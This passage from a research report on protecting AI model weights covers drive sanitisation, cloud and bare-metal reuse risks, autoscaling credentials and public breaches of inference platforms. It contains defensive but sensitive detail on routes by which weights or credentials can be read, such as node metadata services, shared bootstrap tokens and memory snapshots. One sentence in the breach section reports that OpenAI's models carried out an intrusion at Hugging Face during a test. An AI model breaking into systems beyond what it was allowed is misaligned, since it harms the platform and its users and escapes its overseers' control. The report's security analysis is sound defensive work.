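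How much these remnants matter depends on what the drive held. A password fits in a few bytes, so leaving 1% of a drive readable can cause serious harm, but 1% of a model's weights is close to useless. Leftover weights are a greater concern if 90% of the file remains or if the drive's erase command did nothing.

The tests date from 2011, when the command for erasing all blocks, including the hidden ones, existed only in a draft standard and none of the 12 drives supported it. NVMe drives now have a sanitize command with options for erasing the blocks or changing the encryption key, according to Jetico's *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026). Only tests on current drives could show whether each manufacturer has implemented the command properly.

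### Drives that encrypt themselves

Cryptographic erase avoids the problem of hidden pages. If the drive encrypts everything it writes, destroying the key makes all the data unreadable at once, wherever the controller put it. Many drives, known as self-encrypting drives, handle the encryption in their own hardware. The key is also inside the drive, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer.

Trust in drives that encrypt their own data proved misplaced for a number of products. Meijer and van Gastel reverse-engineered the internal software of drives that three manufacturers produced between 2014 and 2018. Their paper, *Self-encrypting deception*, reports that on many models they could recover all the data without knowing any secret.

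One of the weaknesses came from the remapping described above. If a drive stores its encryption key without protection and the owner later sets a password, the drive may write the protected key to a different page, leaving the unprotected one on the old page. TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* reports that Crucial released fixes for all its affected drives. Samsung fixed its portable models and advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption instead.

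Most of the affected products were for consumers. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, Seagate stated in May 2019 that its certified enterprise drives already had protections against these attacks. This is the manufacturer's own claim, but certified drives are closer to what a data centre would use. The flaws show that a drive can advertise strong encryption and still handle its keys badly, with little chance of the customer noticing. They mostly concerned access without the password, so they aren't evidence that deleting the key fails.

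### What NIST recommends now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the guidance that most companies follow on wiping media, SP 800-88. Revision 2 replaced the 2014 edition on 26 September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, keep the three established methods:

- **Clear** replaces the data in every location that the user can address. It stops someone who reads the drive in the ordinary way.
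- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory and leaves the drive usable. Block erase and cryptographic erase both belong here.
- **Destroy** does the same and leaves the drive unusable.

In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that clearing a flash drive may miss data in its spare cells, and they advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times. They prefer sanitising a whole drive to sanitising part of it. They also advise against shredding or pulverising a drive unless its data is in the lowest security category, because even small fragments of a modern chip can hold a lot of data. If a drive that has held valuable weights is to be destroyed, the remaining options are melting it, burning it or breaking it down almost completely.

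Under the draft, cryptographic erase is acceptable only if the drive encrypted the sensitive data before storing it and the owner destroys every copy of the key, including backups. According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, the final text calls for at least 128-bit security strength. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which announces the new edition, says the guide now clarifies when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable. For storage rented as a cloud service, the draft says cryptographic erase may be the only option, because the customer has no access to the physical drives.

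Revision 2 refers readers to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, instead of listing the technique for each kind of device. It puts more weight on policies, records and trust in the manufacturer. Jetico notes that NIST also no longer expects companies to read back a sample of the drive after clearing or purging it, unless their own policy requires it. This looks like a step backwards for anyone guarding weights. The main check is now that the tool reported success and the drive looks healthy. The drive that kept all its data in 2011 would have passed that check, but reading back a few gigabytes would have exposed the failure. Companies should probably still require a read-back for drives that have held a leading model.

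### What cloud providers state about reused drives

Large cloud providers rely on encryption, which they apply beneath the customer's operating system.

| Provider | How it protects data on local drives | When the next customer can no longer read it | What the data survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Encrypts NVMe drives with a key for each customer and volume, held in a hardware module | When the customer stops, hibernates or terminates the machine | Reboots and power failures |
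| Google Cloud | Encrypts all local drives with keys that Google manages | When the machine stops, unless the customer has chosen to preserve the data | Reboots and moves to another host |
| Nebius | Sanitises drives, with extra checks, before reuse | Before another customer receives the drives | Reboots of the operating system |

AWS makes the most specific promise, in *Data protection in Amazon EC2*. The hardware module generates the encryption keys, they never leave it, and AWS staff cannot reach them. AWS destroys the keys when the customer stops or terminates the machine. Customers can neither turn off the encryption nor supply their own key. AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes* describes an exception. If an engineer makes one older type of machine template, which AWS stores in S3, the template includes the data on the local drives. A cached model would then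 have a second copy in S3.

Google's rules leave the data readable in more situations. When Google moves a running machine to another host for maintenance, the local data moves with it, so the original host's drives held the data too. A feature still in preview also lets customers ask Google to keep the data when a machine stops. On Google's managed Kubernetes service, the encryption keys disappear by default when the customer deletes the node. Google Cloud's *Class LocalSsdEncryptionMode (2.59.0)* describes an optional setting that uses a short-lived key, so nobody can recover the drives' data after the node crashes.

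Nebius uses the word "sanitized" without naming the method, which could be anything from clearing a disk to purging it. A company planning to put valuable weights on Nebius's servers should ask which method was used and whether Nebius will share the records.

All three providers keep local data when the customer reboots a server. If a company restarts a server between two jobs, the first job's files will still be on the drive.

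### Renting the whole server

On a virtual machine, the provider's software or add-on hardware sits between the customer and the drive, so the provider can encrypt everything and later discard the key. A customer who rents bare metal runs an operating system directly on the server, but some providers still control the path to the drive. AWS applies the same rules about lost data to its virtual and bare-metal machines, and Google offers bare-metal GPU servers whose drives connect through its own offload hardware. A provider without such hardware depends on its staff or scripts to wipe each server when a customer leaves. If the wipe is incomplete, the next customer may be able to read the last customer's data, or may be harmed by something the last customer left behind.

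Cleaning a server between customers can leave altered software behind, as a 2019 case shows. The security company Eclypsium rented a server from SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal cloud, and made a small change to the software of its baseboard management controller. This is a separate small computer on the main board that lets operators control the server remotely, even when the operating system is off. Eclypsium returned the server and rented the same one again from a different account. It found that IBM's clean-up had removed an extra user account it had created, but not the altered controller software (The Register, 2019). Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne.

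IBM acknowledged on 25 February 2019 that an attacker could use a returned server to attack its next user, and said it would rewrite the management controller's software between customers. Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019) reprinted the notice. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium replied the next day that it still had unauthorised access to IBM's hardware.

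The test exposed no customer's data, and it concerned firmware, not files. But an intruder in the management controller could read or change whatever the next customer put on the machine, including model weights, even if the drive had been perfectly wiped. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) pointed out that a rented server could have passed through dozens of "owners" with direct control of the hardware. The case is more than seven years old and concerns one provider's process at the time, but it is still a good reason to ask a bare-metal provider what it does to firmware, as well as drives, between customers.

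### A key that disappears at every reboot

A company need not rely on the drive's manufacturer or the provider's clean-up. It can encrypt the local drive itself, with a key that never touches the drive:

1. When the node starts, its operating system generates a random key and keeps it only in host memory.
2. The system sets up an encrypted layer over the drive and creates an empty filesystem on it. Linux has had the tools for this for many years.
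3. The node downloads the model. The system encrypts each block before it reaches the drive, so the spare flash and any remapped pages also contain only encrypted data.
4. When the node restarts or loses power, the key is gone. Whatever is on the drive is noise, and the node starts again with a new key.

This meets the conditions for cryptographic erase in NIST's draft, because the data is encrypted from the first write and the key has no backup. It also avoids the draft's objection to software encryption, which is that such products often store their keys on the same drive. The company can inspect the software, but it couldn't inspect the encryption inside a drive.

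How much this helps depends on who uses the drive next.

| Next user of the drive | Without a per-boot key | With a per-boot key |
|---|---|---|
| The same company's next workload, with no reboot | Can read any files left in caches it has access to | The same, because the key is still loaded |
| The same company's next workload, after a reboot | Can still read them | Finds an empty drive |
| Another tenant | Depends on the provider's wipe or key deletion | Finds only encrypted data |
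| Whoever receives a returned or discarded drive | Depends on whether the company sanitised it | Finds only encrypted data |

A per-boot key helps most when a drive is returned. A failed drive may not accept an erase command, yet someone with the right equipment could still read its chips. Warranty exchanges make this worse, since NIST's draft treats media that won't come back as outside the organisation's control. For example, a fleet of 500 nodes with six drives each has 3,000 drives, so a 1% annual failure rate would mean removing 30 a year. If each node spreads a 1 TB model evenly across its six drives, a failed drive holds about 167 GB of it. That is far more than the company would want to send to a repair centre, though it isn't a working copy. With a per-boot key, the company can return the drive as it is, or destroy it as a second precaution.

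Under this scheme, every reboot empties the cache, so the node has to fetch the model again. At the download speed in Kliukovkin's two-machine test, a 1 TB model would take about 55 minutes, though copying from a peer could be much quicker. Encryption also uses some processor time whenever the node reads the file. A company that rarely restarts its nodes will hardly notice either effect.

A company can also undermine the encryption by accident. If the operating system writes part of its memory to an unencrypted disk, as it may in a crash report or when memory runs short, the key may be written too. A drive that held unencrypted weights before the company introduced the scheme still needs a proper purge, because the encryption does not affect data left in old pages. The scheme also covers only the drives it is set up on, so a serving program that saves weights to the unencrypted system disk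 leaves a readable copy there.

Memory can also hold leftover data. Host memory loses its contents without power, but not instantly, and Wei and colleagues cite "cold boot" attacks that recovered data from memory chips after a shutdown. Many newer servers encrypt host memory to protect against such attacks. On AWS's own Graviton processors, for example, the keys stay inside the host and disappear when it reboots. GPU memory also loses its contents without power, but while the GPU stays on, the driver or the chip has to clear the memory between programs. LeftoverLocals, the 2024 flaw that RAND cites, was a failure to keep one program's data from the next. Fully powering off a server before it changes hands is safer than restarting it.

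A per-boot key gives little protection while the node runs. The operating system decrypts the drive for anyone with permission to read the files, so the same people and programs can read the weights as on any other node drive. On a virtual machine without confidential computing, the cloud operator could in principle also read the key from the machine's memory. The key lasts until the node reboots, so if a node stays up for six months, a model that the company retired in the first week may still be on the drive and readable.

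If a node gives each model its own encrypted volume and key, it can evict a retired model by closing the volume and discarding the key, with no reboot. The next workload then cannot read the old model, even with full control of the node, unless someone copied the key while it was in use. NIST's draft describes the same approach for drives that encrypt sections under separate keys. This approach also avoids the trouble Wei and colleagues had with erasing single files.

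## Does automatic scaling widen or narrow exposure?

A fleet that scales automatically rents and returns machines, along with their drives, more often than one that doesn't, and engineers rarely review these decisions. Each machine needs a way to read the weights when it joins, and has held them by the time it leaves.

### How a new machine gets the weights

The cloud provider starts each new machine from a launch template, a saved description that lists the machine type, the disk image to boot from, the start-up script and a cloud role. A role is a set of permissions that programs on the machine can use. Kubernetes' *TLS bootstrapping* describes how the machine then joins the cluster:

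1. The machine boots, and its kubelet finds a bootstrap token in a configuration file. The token is good for little more than requesting a certificate.
2. The kubelet requests a certificate, which will serve as its node identity, the credential that proves to other services what the machine is and what it may fetch.
3. A controller approves the request if the token's group has permission to make it, and signs the certificate.
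4. The cluster now treats the machine as a valid node and assigns a model replica to it.

The weights then arrive by one of the routes described earlier. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-266*, administrators need automatic certificate approval to keep clusters manageable. If a person approved each certificate instead, a fleet that adds 100 nodes a week would need about 14 approvals a day, some of them overnight.

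Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, lets a machine join a cluster because it holds the right role, according to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*. The same role lets the machine download container images from Amazon's registry, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS node IAM role*. If a company using EKS packs model weights into its images, every machine with that role can read them.

### Permission belongs to the template

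None of these steps checks whether anyone meant this machine to have the model. The permission comes with the template, so anyone who can start a machine from it and run a program there can read whatever the role can read. Suppose 15 engineers and two deployment programs can launch nodes in the illustrative fleet. That adds 17 read paths to the 1,115 counted earlier, and a review of who can log in to the registry would miss all of them. Someone who can edit the template has even more power, because a changed start-up script runs on every node launched afterwards.

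An intruder who can't launch a node may be able to impersonate one. Kubernetes allows a whole cluster to share a single bootstrap token, which is hard to keep secret once every node has it. In August 2024, Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described a related flaw in Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service. On clusters with one combination of network settings, an ordinary pod could obtain its node's configuration, including the bootstrap tokens. According to Google Cloud, an attacker could use the tokens to read every secret in the cluster, even from a pod that didn't run as root. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Cloud Native Now published *Azure Flaw Highlights Need to Secure Kubernetes Cloud Clusters*.

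Azure nodes on recent Kubernetes versions now enrol with their own cloud identity. Microsoft's *certificate rotation* says a node can still fall back on a bootstrap token if that enrolment fails, so the token remains worth stealing. Microsoft also announced that Azure would require a dedicated permission to authorise node certificates from 30 November 2026.

Other pods on a genuine node may also be able to use its identity. Cloud machines have a metadata service, a local address from which programs can fetch the machine's credentials. AWS warns that a pod can use the node's permissions this way even if it has its own role, and advises companies to block pods from the service. In Auto Mode, the version of EKS in which AWS manages the nodes, ordinary pods cannot reach the metadata service, according to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*.

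### What the shortcuts leave behind

H Company, which builds AI agents, runs its models on GPU nodes in Kubernetes. Starting a replica of one of its largest models used to take up to 27 minutes, which made it hard to add capacity when demand jumped. *Booting Fast and Slow* (Sinitambirivoutin, Goubet and Manevich, 2026) reports start times up to twelve times shorter for replicas of a model that is already running.

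Under the old method, copying the weights of a 409 GB model from S3 into host memory took nearly 11 minutes. Now the first replica streams the weights from S3 to its GPUs, and later replicas copy them from a running replica's GPUs through NVIDIA's ModelExpress. In a test with a smaller model, each GPU received its 62 GB share in about 1.4 seconds. The change also removed the extra full copy that the old method kept in host memory.

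The faster method leaves fewer copies, but it depends on nodes being able to read each other's GPU memory. The replicas also load compiled code from a cache on a shared filesystem. The cache contains no weights, but an intruder who can write to it might be able to take over every replica that starts later, because new replicas run the code in it.

Most other shortcuts do leave a copy.

| Shortcut | Copy it leaves | When the copy goes | Who or what can read it |
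|---|---|---|---|
| Warm pool of stopped machines | The model on each machine's network disk | When the company deletes the machine and its disk | Anyone who can start the machine or copy the disk |
| Preloaded disk image or volume snapshot | One saved image, plus a disk for each node | The disk goes with the node, the image when someone deletes it | Any account that may create a disk from the image |
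| Shared read-only volume | One volume for many nodes | When someone deletes it | Every node that can attach it |
| Saved process and GPU memory | A file with the loaded model in it | When a retention rule or a person deletes it | Pods and node software with access to the storage |

A warm pool is a group of machines that have already gone through start-up and are waiting for work. EKS node groups have supported them since April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS managed node groups now support EC2 Auto Scaling warm pools* (2026). By default, the pool's size is the difference between the fleet's current target size and its maximum, so a fleet with a target of 500 and a maximum of 700 would keep 200 spare machines. Local drives lose their data when a machine stops, so a company that wants the model ready has to store it on network disks.

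AWS's *Decrease latency for applications with long boot times using warm pools* also describes hibernation, which saves a machine's memory to its root disk. That memory can include cached weight files and the per-boot encryption key described in the previous section, in which case the key would outlast the shutdown.

Google Cloud's *Use secondary boot disks to preload data or container images* explains how to give every new node a disk with the model already on it. Google deletes that disk with the node but keeps the image it came from. Because customers can't change the image on existing nodes, each new model needs a new image and a new group of nodes, and old images accumulate unless someone removes them. Google's sample allowlist admits every disk image in a project. Google's Hyperdisk ML storage instead lets up to 2,500 nodes read one volume at the same time, according to Google Cloud's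 *Accelerate AI/ML data loading with Hyperdisk ML*. This means fewer copies but has the same drawback as any shared filesystem.

The newest shortcut is to save a replica that has already loaded its model and start later replicas from the saved state. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* describes a tool that moves the contents of the GPUs, including the weights, into the program's memory, which Google then saves to a storage bucket. NVIDIA built a similar system. Its snapshot of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes up 129 GiB. NVIDIA's engineers cut the time to restore the program's memory from 119 seconds to 15. Modal, which rents out GPUs, introduced the technique in 2025 (Capelo and Weld, *GPU Memory Snapshots*). Cerebrium's *Reducing GPU Cold Starts with Memory Snapshots* describes another commercial version.

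A memory snapshot contains the weights in decrypted form, even if the company encrypted its weight files. The storage service's own encryption doesn't protect them from anyone with permission to read the bucket. The snapshot also contains any keys the program had loaded, which Google tells customers to re-create after a restore.

Who can read the snapshots depends on how the company installs the software. In the default set-up described in NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, a privileged program on each GPU node mounts the volume that holds the snapshots, so an intruder who controls one node could read every snapshot on the volume. In the alternative set-up, only the pod being saved or restored mounts the volume. When the company deletes the deployment, NVIDIA's software also deletes the snapshots it made automatically, unless the company chooses to keep them.

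The largest models mostly can't use this method yet. Google supports pods with several GPUs only on its smaller L4 chips, and NVIDIA's support for such pods is still in preview.

### How many machines have ever held the model?

If the illustrative fleet of 500 nodes replaces 20% of its machines every week, it brings in 100 different machines a week, or 5,200 a year. Including the original 500, up to 5,700 machines will have held the weights by the end of the year, even though the fleet never has more than 500 at once. The number may be lower in practice, because a provider can give the company a server it has used before.

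The table compares this with a fleet that swaps 100 spare machines in and out, so the same 600 machines circulate all year. The comparison assumes the provider does not erase anything itself.

| What happens to departing machines (illustration) | Machines that have ever held the weights | Machines that may still hold them after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Different machines replace them, nobody erases the cache | 5,700 | 5,700 |
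| Different machines replace them, the company erases the cache on exit | 5,700 | 500 |
| They return to the same pool, nobody erases the cache | 600 | 600 |
| They return to the same pool, the company erases the cache on exit | 600 | 500 |

The erasure has to work almost every time. If it failed on one departing machine in a hundred, 52 machines would leave with a copy each year. A clean-up script can't run on a machine that has crashed, but a per-boot key is lost whenever the machine loses power.

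When a fleet with a warm pool shrinks, AWS by default terminates the surplus machines and launches new ones into the pool. A company can instead set a reuse policy that returns the surplus machines to the pool.

Some real fleets have to replace more than 20% of their machines each week. In EKS Auto Mode, AWS replaces every node after at most 21 days, so a 500-node fleet would have to replace a third of its machines each week. After a year, about 9,200 machines would have held the model.

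A company can also refresh the software without changing the machine. In November 2025, AWS introduced a way to replace the root disk of running machines across a fleet (*Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling now supports root volume replacement through instance refresh*, 2025). The fleet gets a clean operating system and the count stays at 500. The local drives should keep their cached models, because the machines never stop.

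### The case for short-lived nodes, and its limits

Many security engineers see frequent node replacement as a protection. AWS's *Automate cluster infrastructure with EKS Auto Mode* presents the 21-day limit on node lifetime as a security benefit. A new node starts from a known image with current patches, which prevents configuration drift, the gradual build-up of differences between a machine and its template. An intruder on the old node loses their access to it.

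A 21-day limit on node lifetime helps against theft only if the intruder copies the weights slowly. At 10 gigabits per second, a 1 TB model takes about 13 minutes to copy, so the limit makes no difference. An intruder who sends out only 1 GB an hour to avoid attention needs about 42 days and would lose the node first. But they may get into the next node through the same flaw, and if they have altered the template or the machine image, every new node is compromised from the start.

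Short-lived nodes also leave credentials behind. Kubernetes certificates last a year by default, but a node in the illustrative fleet lasts about five weeks, so after a year some 4,700 certificates issued to retired machines would still be valid. Most of the private keys would have disappeared with the machines' disks, but someone could use one that survived in a disk image to pose as a node. EKS avoids this because its nodes identify themselves with temporary cloud credentials.

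Lost evidence may be the most serious drawback. Auto Mode keeps pod logs on a disk that AWS deletes with the node. It also repairs unhealthy nodes by default, according to AWS's *Automatically repair nodes in EKS clusters*, and a repair that replaces the machine destroys any evidence on it. If the company discovers a theft two months later, it will no longer have the node to examine.

Frequent replacement is probably safer for a company that reliably wipes machines before returning them, stores its logs off those machines and tightly restricts who can change the template. Without those measures, a company would be better off keeping 500 machines it knows than cycling through 5,700 and returning most of them.

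### Giving the weights to the workload, not the machine

The most useful fix is to give permission to read weights to the model server's service account instead of the node's role. On EKS, the cluster issues a signed token to each pod, and AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials. A storage policy can then limit access to one service account. AWS warns that the policy must also name the namespace and the cluster, because another cluster can have an account with the same name. AWS's sample policy allows every S3 operation, including deletion, but a model server only needs to read one model's files.

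If each model has its own account, a machine started from the template can't fetch any weights until the cluster assigns it a pod that serves a model. Separate accounts don't help if the weights are in a container image that the node downloads with its own role. The company also has to control which machines can join the cluster, because a fake node that the cluster accepts could receive a pod and its credentials.

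People can approve the template and the maximum size of the fleet, even though they can't approve every node. RAND's SL3 similarly lets executives approve a fixed number of copies in advance. Kubernetes lets an outside program approve certificate requests, and that program could reject any request from a machine that isn't on the cloud provider's list of those launched from the approved template. Administrators can give every node its own bootstrap token and can shorten certificate lifetimes with one setting. Some servers can also supply hardware-signed evidence of the software they are running, which is harder to fake than a token.

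Nodes should send their logs to separate storage continuously, not when they shut down. Auto Mode can upload a node's system logs to S3, but only if someone requests them while the node still exists. The company should also record which machine held which model, and for how long, because it can't reconstruct the list of 5,700 machines from the 500 still running.

Disk images, warm-pool disks and memory snapshots belong in the same inventory as the registry copies, with a list of readers and a deletion date for each. Otherwise a company can delete a retired model from its registry and every running node but leave a copy in a disk image. Memory snapshots need the strictest rules, since anyone who can read one gets decrypted weights and possibly the server's keys.

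## What have breaches of inference platforms exposed?

Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed in November 2026 that intruders had reached unfinished models belonging to some of its customers. Public cases like this are rare. Most other evidence comes from researchers who found and reported ways into two similar platforms in 2024, and from a model that leaked after its developer gave a copy to a customer.

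Fireworks is best known for serving open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them. But customers also fine-tune models (train them further on their own data), and they usually want to keep the resulting weights private.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks in October 2026

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company first reported that the intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

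The second intrusion began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruder went through the provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Fireworks as saying that this "led to additional customer data impact". The company detected the intrusion the same day and saw no successful attack on its customer-facing systems after 25 October, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

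Fireworks published an update on 9 November, after bringing in investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The investigators had found that the intruders reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Press accounts differ on which intrusion caused which loss, and some, including Stan's *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (2026), do not separate the losses by intrusion.

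| Account | Misused credentials, found 6 October | Development machines, reached 24 October |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal | Account and billing information, secrets, datasets, incomplete models | Tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to an unnamed source |
| David | Account and billing information, secrets, datasets, incomplete model weights | Further customer data, not itemised |
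| Greig | Account and billing information, secrets | Internal data, billing records, datasets, "other AI-related data" |
| 杨 | Secrets from evaluation jobs | A larger leak of customer data, not itemised |

The incomplete models were most likely exposed in the first intrusion. Bloomberg's reporters explicitly link them to the investigation of the early October breach, and David places them there too. But the "other AI-related data" that Greig mentions could include weights, so the second intrusion may also have exposed some.

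### What the Fireworks customers lost

Fireworks' phrase "incomplete models" could mean either that training had not finished or that some files were missing. If training had not finished, the intruder may have a working model that is somewhat worse than the final one. If files were missing, the model would not run as it stood, though the thief of a fine-tuned open model might be able to fill the gaps with parts of the public original. Stan calls the weights "unfinished", which suggests the first meaning.

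Engineers often save a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a file of changes to apply to a public model. An adapter can be less than 1% of the full model's size, so a thief can copy it in seconds. Combined with the public weights, it gives the thief the customer's entire fine-tuned model. It is not known whether the stolen models were adapters.

The loss probably did not come from the inference servers. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no impact on its inference product or on two others, Training SDK and Nexus. Those products keep no customer data by default. Such a policy can cover prompts and answers, which a server can discard after replying, but the provider must keep a customer's weights for as long as it serves the model. A customer who asks only about data retention will not learn who can read its weights.

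In the first intrusion, a credential gave read access, and in the second, access came through infrastructure that Fireworks rented. Plans for protecting a serving fleet rarely cover development machines, although engineers use them to prepare and test the models that the fleet serves. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first obtained its credentials. It is also not public how many models the intruders reached, whose they were, or whether anyone has used them since.

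The stolen secrets may matter more than the models. A customer's token can open systems that Fireworks does not run, including storage where the customer keeps complete weights. Two customers have described how intruders moved on from Fireworks to their own data, though neither reported losing a model:

- Uber reported that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for it. This happened on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun containing it. Uber cut the connection on 9 October, when Fireworks told it.
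- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a bucket of records from its coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's own cache served to users for about 11 hours on 29 October.

Both companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused both. Still, the Uber case shows a weakness in revoking credentials after a breach. A provider can cancel its own passwords within minutes, but credentials for a customer's systems can keep working until the customer learns of the breach and revokes them.

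Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, removing excess permissions and restricting network access, according to 杨. It also suspended self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some services and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra storage protection. These measures are consistent with both read paths.

Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice called LLMjacking that runs up usage on the victim's account. Greig reports that Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some victims. Bot Mutiny could not check Fireworks' attribution, and Claims Journal reports it only for the first intrusion. If the attribution is right, weights were probably not the main target, since a group can resell access to a running service without a copy of the model or the hardware to run it.

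### Models that customers supply

Some inference platforms let customers upload a model and run it on shared machines. An uploaded model can contain a program, which creates a risk that a company serving only its own models does not have. In 2024, Wiz tested what such a program could reach on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core.

Hugging Face hosts a large public collection of models and offers a service that runs them. One common format for saving weights can include code that runs when a server loads the file. Wiz uploaded a model containing such code, which ran inside a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The code could then obtain the node's identity from the metadata service, a route that AWS warns its customers to block.

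Replicate runs models that customers package as containers, so every upload includes code. Wiz found that a container it uploaded could interfere with a queue that held many customers' requests and results.

| Platform | Cause | Reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, inference service | Pods could use their node's identity | Secrets and other workloads in the cluster, potentially including other customers' private models | Hugging Face addressed the flaw, and Wiz advised blocking pods from the metadata service |
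| Hugging Face, app hosting | One registry credential was valid for too many images | Reading and replacing other customers' container images | Hugging Face addressed the flaw |
| Replicate | Customer containers could reach a shared request queue | Reading and changing other customers' requests and results, and querying their private models | Replicate fixed it after Wiz's report in January 2024 |

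In all three cases, read access came through shared infrastructure, but the possible access to private models differed. At Hugging Face, an attacker might have reached the weight files themselves, though Wiz described this as a risk and did not report opening any customer's private model. At Replicate, Wiz showed that an attacker could have queried a private model. The answers might give clues about its training data, but querying doesn't by itself reveal the weights.

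Neither platform reported that anyone had exploited these flaws before Wiz found them, but a platform can rule out earlier misuse only if it kept the right logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out an intrusion at Hugging Face during a test. Neither Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) nor OpenAI's account (2026) mentions private model files, so it is unclear whether the intrusion reached any.

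A platform can refuse weight formats that carry code and accept only files that contain numbers. This closes the first route at Hugging Face but doesn't help Replicate, where customers need to run their own programs. Such a platform has to assume that every upload is hostile, and it can give each customer a separate virtual machine that cannot reach shared services. Customers who want their weights to stay private should ask whether other customers' code runs on the same nodes, because sharing nodes affects the number of ways to read the weights far more than the provider's encryption does.

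### The copy that Mistral gave away

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like the models of Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had built it by further training Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to start working with a few customers quickly.

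The leaked files were quantised. The largest version used about 5 bits per parameter and took up roughly 45 GB, about a third of the model's 16-bit size, but users found it good enough to compare with the best models of the day. This supports RAND's advice to assume that the useful part of a model is much smaller than the original file.

The leak came from the customer's copy of the model. The files were on the customer's own systems, where at least one employee could read them, so nobody had to break into Mistral and no control on Mistral's servers could have prevented the leak. Mensch said the copy was watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark, but did not explain how the mark worked or whether Mistral used it to find the leaker. The customer's name and the number of other customers who had the model are not public.

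Something similar happened to Meta in 2023, when it gave the first Llama model to approved researchers and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In both cases, the developer chose to hand over a plaintext copy and relied mainly on a contract to protect it. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and the leak mattered less because the model was old. A company that licensed its best model this way could not get it back after a single leak.

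### No confirmed theft from a leading laboratory's servers

As of early December 2026, no leading AI laboratory has publicly confirmed that anyone stole its model weights from the machines that serve them. The closest case at an inference provider is Fireworks, but it reported no impact on its inference service, and the models belonged to its customers. The Mistral and Llama weights leaked from copies outside the developers' server fleets. Wiz found what an attacker could have reached and reported the flaws so that the platforms could fix them.

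The lack of reports is some evidence that such thefts are rare. Leading laboratories employ thousands of people, and outside investigators, journalists and rivals watch them. A criminal group with a famous model would have reasons to publish it or demand a ransom, and a published copy would be hard to hide, as the Mistral case shows.

Theft of weights is easier to miss than most crimes because the owner still has the model afterwards. On a serving node, it can look like an ordinary restart, and the node may be gone before anyone investigates. Uber's alerts did not fire while the attacker read its data, because the attacker was using valid credentials. Uber learned of the theft from Fireworks. A company that knows it has an intruder can still take weeks to work out the damage. Fireworks, with help from professional investigators, took about a month to go from having no evidence of access to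 customers' models to confirming it.

A company that does find a theft may also keep it quiet. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data. The incident became public more than a year later, when people told a reporter about it. Uber's loss became public within five weeks, after Uber had filed notices with several US states because the stolen data included driver's licences. The theft of a model's weights would not normally lead to such notices, because weights are not customers' personal records.

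The attackers most likely to steal a leading model, such as state intelligence services, would have the least reason to reveal the theft, because they could run the model on their own machines for years. The criminals found most often in breaches of AI platforms want credentials and computing power, so cases like Fireworks provide little evidence about attackers who want the weights.

How much the lack of a public case should lower an estimate that a theft has happened depends on what share of thefts would become public. To use invented figures, an analyst might start by thinking there is a 20% chance that a leading laboratory has had a model stolen from its inference servers. If nine in ten such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of a public case should lower the estimate to about 2%. If only three in ten would have, it should lower the estimate to only about 15%. Nobody knows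 the true share, but the reasons above suggest it is closer to three in ten, at least for thefts by states.

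## What does encrypting the weight files achieve, and where does it stop?

Default storage encryption doesn't stop someone with a stolen login from reading the weights. A company can protect against this by encrypting the weight files itself before uploading them and handing out the key separately. Any copy of the encrypted file is then useless without the key. The protection lasts until a serving node decrypts the weights to run them.

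### Two keys, one inside the other

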